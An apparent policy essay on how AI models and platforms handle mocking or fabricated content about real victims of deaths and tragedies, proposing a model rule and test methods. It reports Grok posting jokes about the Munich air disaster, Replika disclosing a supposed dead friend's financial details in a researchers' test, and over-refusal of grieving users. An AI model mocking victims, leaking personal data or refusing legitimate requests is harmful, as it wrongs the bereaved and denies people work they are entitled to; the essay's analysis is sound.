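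YouTube bans content "reveling in or mocking the death or serious injury of an identifiable individual". The rule applies to videos, video descriptions and comments, whether or not they are realistic or made with AI. YouTube also forbids content that denies or plays down someone's role as a victim of a well-documented violent event. In a guide to its hate and harassment rules, it counts being such a victim, or a victim's relative, as a protected attribute alongside race and religion.

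YouTube makes exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic work, and for scripted satire, though it warns that claiming to be joking is not enough. It has no exception for videos made with a family's permission, so parents who post an avatar of their son describing the shooting that killed him would have to argue that it was documentary or art. A first violation usually brings removal and a warning. Three strikes within 90 days can end a channel, and YouTube may close a channel immediately if it is devoted entirely to breaking a rule, which could apply to accounts that make the same kind of video about one victim after another.

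When the BBC asked TikTok about the James Bulger clips in 2023, the company said that it did not allow synthetic media showing a young person. Its rules have also restricted synthetic likenesses of private adults. These rules are easier to apply than a ban on mockery because moderators don't have to judge tone. Meta's bullying rules have for some years protected private people from users who celebrate or mock their deaths, while giving public figures less protection. Its moderators therefore have to decide, for example, whether a woman whose killing has been national news for a week is still a private person.

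X relies more on relatives. Its *California Terms of Service Report* for the second half of 2024 describes a "Moment of Death" rule. Relatives or legal representatives can ask X to remove content that depicts someone at the moment of death, or immediately before or after it. The rule suits a leaked photograph of a body. It might also cover the invented scene of Good on the ground with an officer's knee on her neck, but probably not one in which she drives safely away. A written joke about Munich depicts nobody, so the rule would not have helped the people Grok's posts offended.

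### What happens after a complaint

The clearest figures on enforcement come from the journalist Alexios Mantzarlis, who flagged videos to three companies before publishing his report in January 2026. The videos included clips of people who had died tragically, such as the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Mantzarlis reported the following responses.

| Platform | Videos flagged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
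| TikTok | 102 | Deleted 41 and added AI labels to some of the others |
| Meta | 4 | Promised to review them |
| YouTube | 3 | Found no violation and labelled one |

TikTok left about three in five of the videos online, though it may have had good reasons in some cases. YouTube's decisions are harder to understand because it already had its rule against mocking a death, and Mantzarlis describes the videos he found as mocking how people died. Perhaps the moderators accepted the three videos as satire. The sample is too small to show how often YouTube makes such decisions, but it shows that a specific rule doesn't guarantee removal. Both platforms also used labels, which leave the mockery in place.

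These figures do not measure how much the platforms catch by themselves, because a reporter pointed out the videos. A reporter about to publish also probably gets a quicker and more careful answer than a parent using an online form. Organisations can have the same advantage. Sports Illustrated reports that when Liverpool and Manchester United complained about Grok's posts, X removed the posts later that Sunday.

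In December 2024 Futurism found Character.AI chatbots of children killed in the school shootings at Sandy Hook, Columbine and Robb Elementary. The company removed only some of them, even after the reporters pointed them out, according to Futurism's *Insult to Injury*. Lawyers for the family of Sewell Setzer III later found several chatbots of him on the same service. He had killed himself at 14, minutes after exchanging messages with a Character.AI bot, according to Fortune (2025), and his family already blamed the service for his death.

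### What models refuse

Direct tests can show what a model will do, whatever its maker's policy. In a small test reported in *Dead Men Tell No Tales*, Van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou (2025), of the University of California, Irvine, each opened one account with ChatGPT and one with Replika, a companion app. They gave each chatbot invented personal details, including a fake credit card number. A day later they claimed that the account belonged to a friend who had died, and asked the chatbot to pretend to be that friend to make them feel better. ChatGPT declined, but Replika agreed and disclosed the supposed dead friend's personal and financial details.

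The test involved six accounts, two products and a sympathetic request from someone claiming to be in mourning. Both products have probably changed since. A chatbot that refuses to play a dead friend might still write a joke about a plane crash, because the joke requires no impersonation. A systematic test would put the same requests to several models, varying whether the victim was famous, how recently they had died and whether the user wanted a biography, a tribute or an insult. It would also need to count refusals of legitimate requests, since a model could avoid every insult by refusing to discuss the dead at all. No such test appears to exist, so outsiders can judge the models only from individual incidents.

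### Who the rules miss

OpenAI's offers to estates concerned public figures. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert quoted in Hoodline (2025), observed that many dead people "don't have well-known or well-resourced estates to represent them". Someone like Asiah Kudi, whose mother left her to die, may also have no suitable relative to complain. YouTube's rule works better in such cases because any viewer can report a video, and the company doesn't need to find out what the family thinks.

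Policies can miss written abuse more easily than video. OpenAI's rule on likeness mainly covers pictures and voices that could pass for real. A request for jokes about a named victim would have to fall under the general ban on harassment, and it is unclear whether anyone can harass a person who has died. The companies have left moderators to answer a version of the philosophers' question about whether the dead can be wronged. YouTube avoids that question because its rule forbids mocking a death and doesn't have to say who the victim is.

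Rules that depend on a complaint work worst in the first days after a death, when a family is least able to make one. X users were altering photographs of Renée Good within hours of her shooting. Relatives first have to learn that such images exist, and a court may have to appoint a legal representative before that person can act for the estate. The usage policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and SpaceXSI contain no special measures for this period, although a company could learn from news reports whose name to watch for.

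Innocent mistakes can also happen in those first days. The false portraits of the two Cleveland police officers didn't use either man's real face, so OpenAI's rule on likeness hardly fits them. Google's rule on impersonation wouldn't apply either, because whoever made the portraits apparently didn't mean to deceive anyone.

Relatives who do complain may have to search for the material, watch it and prove who they are. Companies already check such proof when relatives ask about a dead person's account. According to van Kempen and colleagues, X will deactivate a dead user's account when a verified relative sends documents, and Google accepts requests from close relatives to delete an account or obtain its contents. Facebook users can name someone to look after their page after they die. These procedures can help a father close his dead daughter's account, but they give him no say over a stranger's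 imitation of her.

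## What should a policy on real tragedies say?

A company could start from the reasons against degrading fabrications and work out what a model should refuse for each reason, instead of revising its rules after each complaint, as OpenAI did.

On views that count the dead as victims, a model should refuse some requests even when no mourner is likely to see the result. If only the living can be wronged, the decision depends on whether the material hurts the bereaved or damages a mourning community's record or standing.

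Sceptics think the material wrongs none of these parties, but they would still refuse to help a user deceive viewers or harass a widow, since those acts wrong living people on any view.

### Eight requests

| Request | The dead person's wishes | The dead person's dignity | The bereaved | The community | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joke about how a murder victim died | Refuse, unless she would have welcomed it | Refuse | Refuse if it could reach them | Refuse if it demeans a group | Allow |
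| A realistic video of a killed child describing the killing | No answer for a small child | Refuse | Refuse, unless the parents ask | Refuse if it invents events | Allow with a label |
| A documentary reconstruction without faces | Allow | Allow | Allow, but warn families | Allow if accurate | Allow |
| Satire of the officials responsible | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| A mother's portrait of her dead son | Allow, unless he objected | Allow | Allow | Allow, with respect for custom | Allow |
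| A novelist's scene of a real massacre | Allow, with care over named victims | Allow, unless it degrades them | Allow | Allow, unless it shifts the blame | Allow |
| A pupil's letter in a historical victim's voice | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow if it fits the record | Allow |
| Mockery of a long-dead ruler | Slight objection | Allow if it targets his conduct | Allow | Allow, unless it targets a living people | Allow |

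None of these views gives a good reason to refuse the last six requests outright. Suppose a film-maker wants to show the pens at Hillsborough filling up, with faceless figures placed according to the inquest evidence. The film misuses nobody's likeness, but it could still distress families. Under Britain's Broadcasting Code, programme makers should try "to reduce the potential distress to victims and/or relatives" unless there is good reason not to (Simkins, *BBC footage of dying journalist Lyra McKee ruled highly intrusive*). According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, this rule covers dramatic reconstructions and puts the emphasis on telling relatives in advance.

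The BBC's *Newsnight* showed footage of Lyra McKee, a journalist shot dead in Northern Ireland, without telling her family. Ofcom upheld a complaint made on her behalf (*Complaint by Mrs Nichola Corner on behalf of the Ms Lyra McKee*, 2020). A model can't call relatives, but it can remind the film-maker to do so.

Satire of officials is easier to allow. A sketch in which a police commander blames the gate for opening itself mocks him, so concern for the dead gives the company no reason to refuse it. If he is alive, the company has to consider libel.

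A novelist may write killers who jeer at the people they shoot. A model that treated every cruel sentence about a victim as mockery would refuse to write the scene, even though the novelist wants readers to hate the characters who are being cruel. Inventing the victims avoids most of the remaining objections. Ofcom made some allowance for fiction in the case of ITV's police drama *Scott & Bailey*, which drew on real life. It accepted that the programme was not strictly a "dramatic reconstruction" and found no breach of its rule on consent.

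A pupil who writes a letter home as a boy trapped in a mine invents words for a dead person. But the teacher knows who wrote it, and the exercise takes the boy's death seriously. A teacher with doubts could follow Morris and Brubaker's suggestion that AI could represent a type of person, such as a "citizen of Pompeii", instead of an individual. This approach suits a classroom better than social media, where pictures of invented victims can confuse the historical record, as the German memorials warned.

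The views differ on the first two requests. If a user asks for a joke about the murder of Marian, the woman in the earlier example, anyone who thinks the joke would wrong her will want the model to refuse even if the user keeps it private. Someone who thinks it could wrong only her husband will want the model to refuse only if the joke might reach him. In practice they usually agree that the model should refuse, because it can't tell whether he will see the joke.

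The disagreement over the child's video is sharper if the parents ask for it. For people who consider only the bereaved, the parents' request largely settles whether to make it. For those who think the child has a claim of their own, it also depends on what the parents want the child to say. A video in which a dead girl talks about her favourite dinosaur is different from one in which she describes her murder. A company could help with the first and suggest using a narrator instead for the second.

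Companies can choose a rule without settling the philosophical question. If a model refuses to joke about Marian's death, the user loses a joke he could write himself. If it writes the joke, it helps to wrong somebody, unless the sceptics are right. This reasoning doesn't justify refusing everything that anyone considers wrong. Cartoons of religious figures, for example, can be part of an argument about religion, and a refusal would suppress that argument. A joke at the expense of a murdered woman has no comparable value.

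### Proposals for wanted recreations

Most published proposals deal with services that recreate the dead for people who miss them. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) sets some of the strictest conditions. The person should have authorised the recreation while alive, and the people who use it should consent too. It should draw only on material supplied with consent, invent no new memories and stay mostly private, and the heirs should be able to shut it down. Spitale and Germani would exclude the courtroom video of Christopher Pelkey because dying might have changed his outlook in ways that no data about him could capture.

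These conditions would rule out almost every video that strangers have made of murder victims. Spitale and Germani say a likeness shouldn't become "a spectacle, a meme, or a political symbol" without explicit permission. But the conditions would also rule out the avatar that Joaquin Oliver's parents made, since few 17-year-olds leave instructions for their likeness. The conditions also don't cover a written joke about the Munich air disaster, because it doesn't recreate anyone. Spitale and Germani list harassment and defamation of the dead among the malicious uses that need urgent attention, but propose no separate rule for them.

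According to the University of Cambridge, two of its researchers recommend that services prevent disrespectful uses of chatbots that simulate the dead, such as advertising or an active presence on social media. A company can build these limits into its own product, but someone who posts a mocking clip from an anonymous account will ignore the recommendation.

Shi and DiFranzo propose affected-party standing, which fits unwanted material better. A provider would have to accept an objection from anyone with a plausible stake, preserve the disputed material, state on what authority the creator acted and explain its decision. The objector would not get an automatic veto. This would have given the father of the singer Qiao Renliang a procedure to use when strangers animated his son. But the procedure begins only once the material exists, so it can't replace a rule about what a model will make.

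### The parts of a rule

A model policy based on the eight requests might read:

> Do not ridicule real people for how they died or suffered, sexualise them, or accuse victims of causing a disaster when the evidence does not support it. Do not make a realistic likeness of a victim speak or act without the victim's consent or, if the victim left no instructions, the close family's. Otherwise, help with requests about the dead, including grim, angry, satirical and fictional ones.

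The policy should cover text as well as pictures, and victims whom a user identifies only by context, such as "the players who died at Munich". It should also cover deaths that the news would not report as tragedies, since a joke about a neighbour's fatal cancer is cruel for the same reasons. Rules designed for photographs can miss fabrications. For example, X's *Deceased individuals* (2023) covers images "taken" around the time of someone's death, a word that fits photographs better than generated images.

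The ban on false accusations should protect victims but leave official findings open to challenge. The first Hillsborough inquests ended in 1991 with verdicts of accidental death, and the victims' families spent decades arguing that the verdicts were wrong. A model that refused to contradict those verdicts would have hindered the families.

A model should help by default when a request falls outside the rule, and it can often help with part of a forbidden request. If a fan asks for vulgar comments about a rival club, for example, the model can write them about the club's defending. The rule should make exceptions for consent, satire of people for what they did, and work that quotes abuse to study or respond to it. The satire exception should cover a killer who dies in his own attack on the same terms as the officials.

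A policy should consider how much time has passed, but a fixed number of years is a poor match for the reasons that time matters. Morris and Brubaker suggest separate policies for private people, recent public figures and distant historical figures, partly because an unauthorised recreation of a recent figure may distress relatives. They cite an AI comedy special from January 2024 that imitated George Carlin and upset his daughter. Permission for a replica therefore matters most while close relatives are alive.

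It is harder to say when ridicule of the dead becomes acceptable. Most people would find it absurd for a model to refuse jokes about beheaded Tudor queens, so a permanent ban seems too strict. A policy could relax its limits on ridicule once everyone who knew the victims has died, except for jokes that also demean living people, as jokes about slave ships do. The Munich air disaster hasn't reached that point, since anyone who lost a parent in it as an infant would be nearly 70 now.

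A family's consent should permit a replica of the dead person, but not ridicule or a false accusation. Their objection to a book, film or news report should lead to further review. For example, under the BBC's *Section 6 Fairness*, a drama that significantly portrays a real person against the surviving family's wishes needs approval from a senior editorial director before the BBC commits to it.

#### Refusing and removing

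When a model refuses a request, it has little information about the user's purpose, but the user can still write or draw the thing themselves. A platform can see the finished post, its caption and its audience. This context matters because a clip that should be removed from a mocking account may belong in a news report about such accounts. But removal takes down something a person has already said, so the platform should give that person a reason and a way to appeal.

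Removal also often comes late. *Deepfake cyberbullying, social media platform policies, and regulatory responses* reports that, of the harassment and bullying TikTok removed in the last quarter of 2025, 84.1% was removed within 24 hours and 58.1% before anyone had seen it. People had therefore seen about four in ten of the removed items, and the figures leave out whatever TikTok missed.

Some reports get no review. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions, describes one such case in *Non-Public Figures Need More Protection Over Sexualized Deepfakes*. Two users reported a sexualised video of a private person to Meta, and one appealed when it stayed up, but Meta didn't review the post until the Board raised the case. Meta then decided to keep it up, though the Board found that it broke Meta's rules. A bereaved family could meet the same obstacles, which makes refusing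 to generate harmful content more valuable, particularly where a company's chatbot publishes its own replies, as Grok does on X.

### The first hours

The training data of a model trained last year may include a person who died this morning, but not the death. Dolly Parton died on 25 August 2026, and two days later Mashable found at least three YouTube videos with fabricated pictures of her in a hospital gown, according to SmarterArticles' *Dolly Parton and the Tribute Flood* (2026). A model without access to the news would have treated her as a living singer.

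The best protection in those hours comes from rules that don't require the model to know about a death. If a model never undresses real people in photographs, it will refuse to put Renée Good in a bikini whether or not it has heard of her. The request often makes the death clear, as when a user asks for a woman to joke about being shot. A model should also not invent a realistic face for a named private person without clearly saying that the face is invented, which would have prevented the false portraits of the two Cleveland officers.

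For the rest, a company could search the news when a request names someone, or keep a temporary list of people in reports of recent deaths. Either method will copy mistakes from early reports. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that Channel 4 News named two men as dead three days after an aircraft crashed on to a road in Sussex in 2015, before anyone had formally declared them dead. Either method can also confuse people who share a name. The list should therefore make a model more careful about ridicule and replicas, but should never lead it to announce that someone has died.

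### Who is a relative?

Of the 93 services that Shi and DiFranzo audited, 53 took the uploader's word that they had the authority to create a representation, and 11 described checking identity. How much proof a company should require depends on what the claim would let the uploader do. A mother who wants to see how her son would have looked at twenty should not have to upload his death certificate, because a stranger who lied to get the same portrait would still end up with a kind picture. Anyone who wants to publish a speaking replica should have to prove their relationship to the dead person, and the company should check whether other close relatives object.

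Complaints need a quicker procedure. If a complaint is plausible, a platform could hide the clip for a few days and ask for documents afterwards. People would sometimes abuse this to suppress a true story about a relative, so platforms should hide only realistic fabrications this way, not journalism. Anyone should be able to report ridicule of a victim, because some victims have no relative who will act.

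People could also choose someone in advance to report violations for them. The Oversight Board wants Meta to let users name trusted "connected accounts" that can do this, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta’s Oversight Board urges stronger protections for ordinary people against sexualized deepfakes* (2026). The proposal concerns sexualised deepfakes, but a company could let the arrangement continue after death, so that a friend would not have to prove their right to report in the week of the funeral.

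### Where critics have a point

Nobody can define ridicule precisely. A widow may joke about the absurd way her husband died, and survivors of disasters often share humour that would be vile from a stranger. A model has only the conversation as evidence, so it will sometimes misjudge such jokes. Ofcom's code is vague too, because it depends on whether distress is "warranted", but broadcasters can learn from the decisions Ofcom publishes. AI companies could also publish their decisions on difficult cases, without repeating the abuse.

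Customs about the dead also differ. Morris and Brubaker note that Māori regard ancestors as guardians who support their descendants, and that Chinese practices for communicating with ancestors might look unhealthy to Western observers. A family that wants to consult a grandfather's likeness shouldn't be told it is in denial. Elsewhere, even a flattering portrait of someone who has just died can offend. A single worldwide rule on portraits would fail one of these groups, which is a reason to limit firm prohibitions to ridicule, sexualisation and false blame, and otherwise follow the family's customs.

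Political pressure is the most serious danger. Governments will want a company to protect their soldiers and officials, as China does with its "heroes and martyrs", and partisans will want it to protect only their own side's dead. The rule should name no protected events, and it should protect people from ridicule but not the causes they died for. Even with such a rule, a list compiled from news reports will leave out victims whom journalists ignore.

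Needless refusals also harm people. A historian may need a translation of Nazi propaganda that mocks murdered Jews. A father who asks for help with a poem about how his daughter died may get a helpline number instead. If the distress of the bereaved is a reason for the rule, the father's distress at that reply is a reason to apply it carefully.

### Testing the rule

Testers should count both forbidden outputs and needless refusals. The most informative test uses pairs of similar requests, such as one for a joke about the Hillsborough dead and one for an explanation of why chants about them hurt. A model that applies the rule will refuse the joke and give the explanation, while one that reacts to the word "Hillsborough" will refuse both.

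Even an accurate filter can refuse many legitimate requests, because most people who ask about the dead mean no harm. Suppose 1% of a million requests are abusive. A filter that catches 95% of the abusive requests and wrongly refuses 2% of the rest would stop 9,500 abusive requests and 19,800 legitimate ones, so about two-thirds of its refusals would be mistakes. Testers should estimate how common abuse is before deciding what error rate they can accept.

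They should also try the same request with different victims. A police officer killed on duty and a person killed by police should get the same protection, as should victims from rich and poor countries. TechCrunch's *You can't libel the dead* found uneven protection in Sora 2, which refused to depict Michael Jackson, who died in 2009, and Jimmy Carter, who died in 2024, but generated Robin Williams, who died in 2014. No cut-off based on the date of death would produce that pattern.

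Testers can imitate the first hours after an event by using deaths that happened after the model's training data ends. Complaint handling needs a separate test, and Shi and DiFranzo suggest sending companies standard objections and recording what evidence each company demands, whether it suspends the material and how long the process takes. When a model fails a test for ridicule, it produces insults about real people. Testers should delete these after scoring them, and nobody should ask a bereaved parent to do the scoring.
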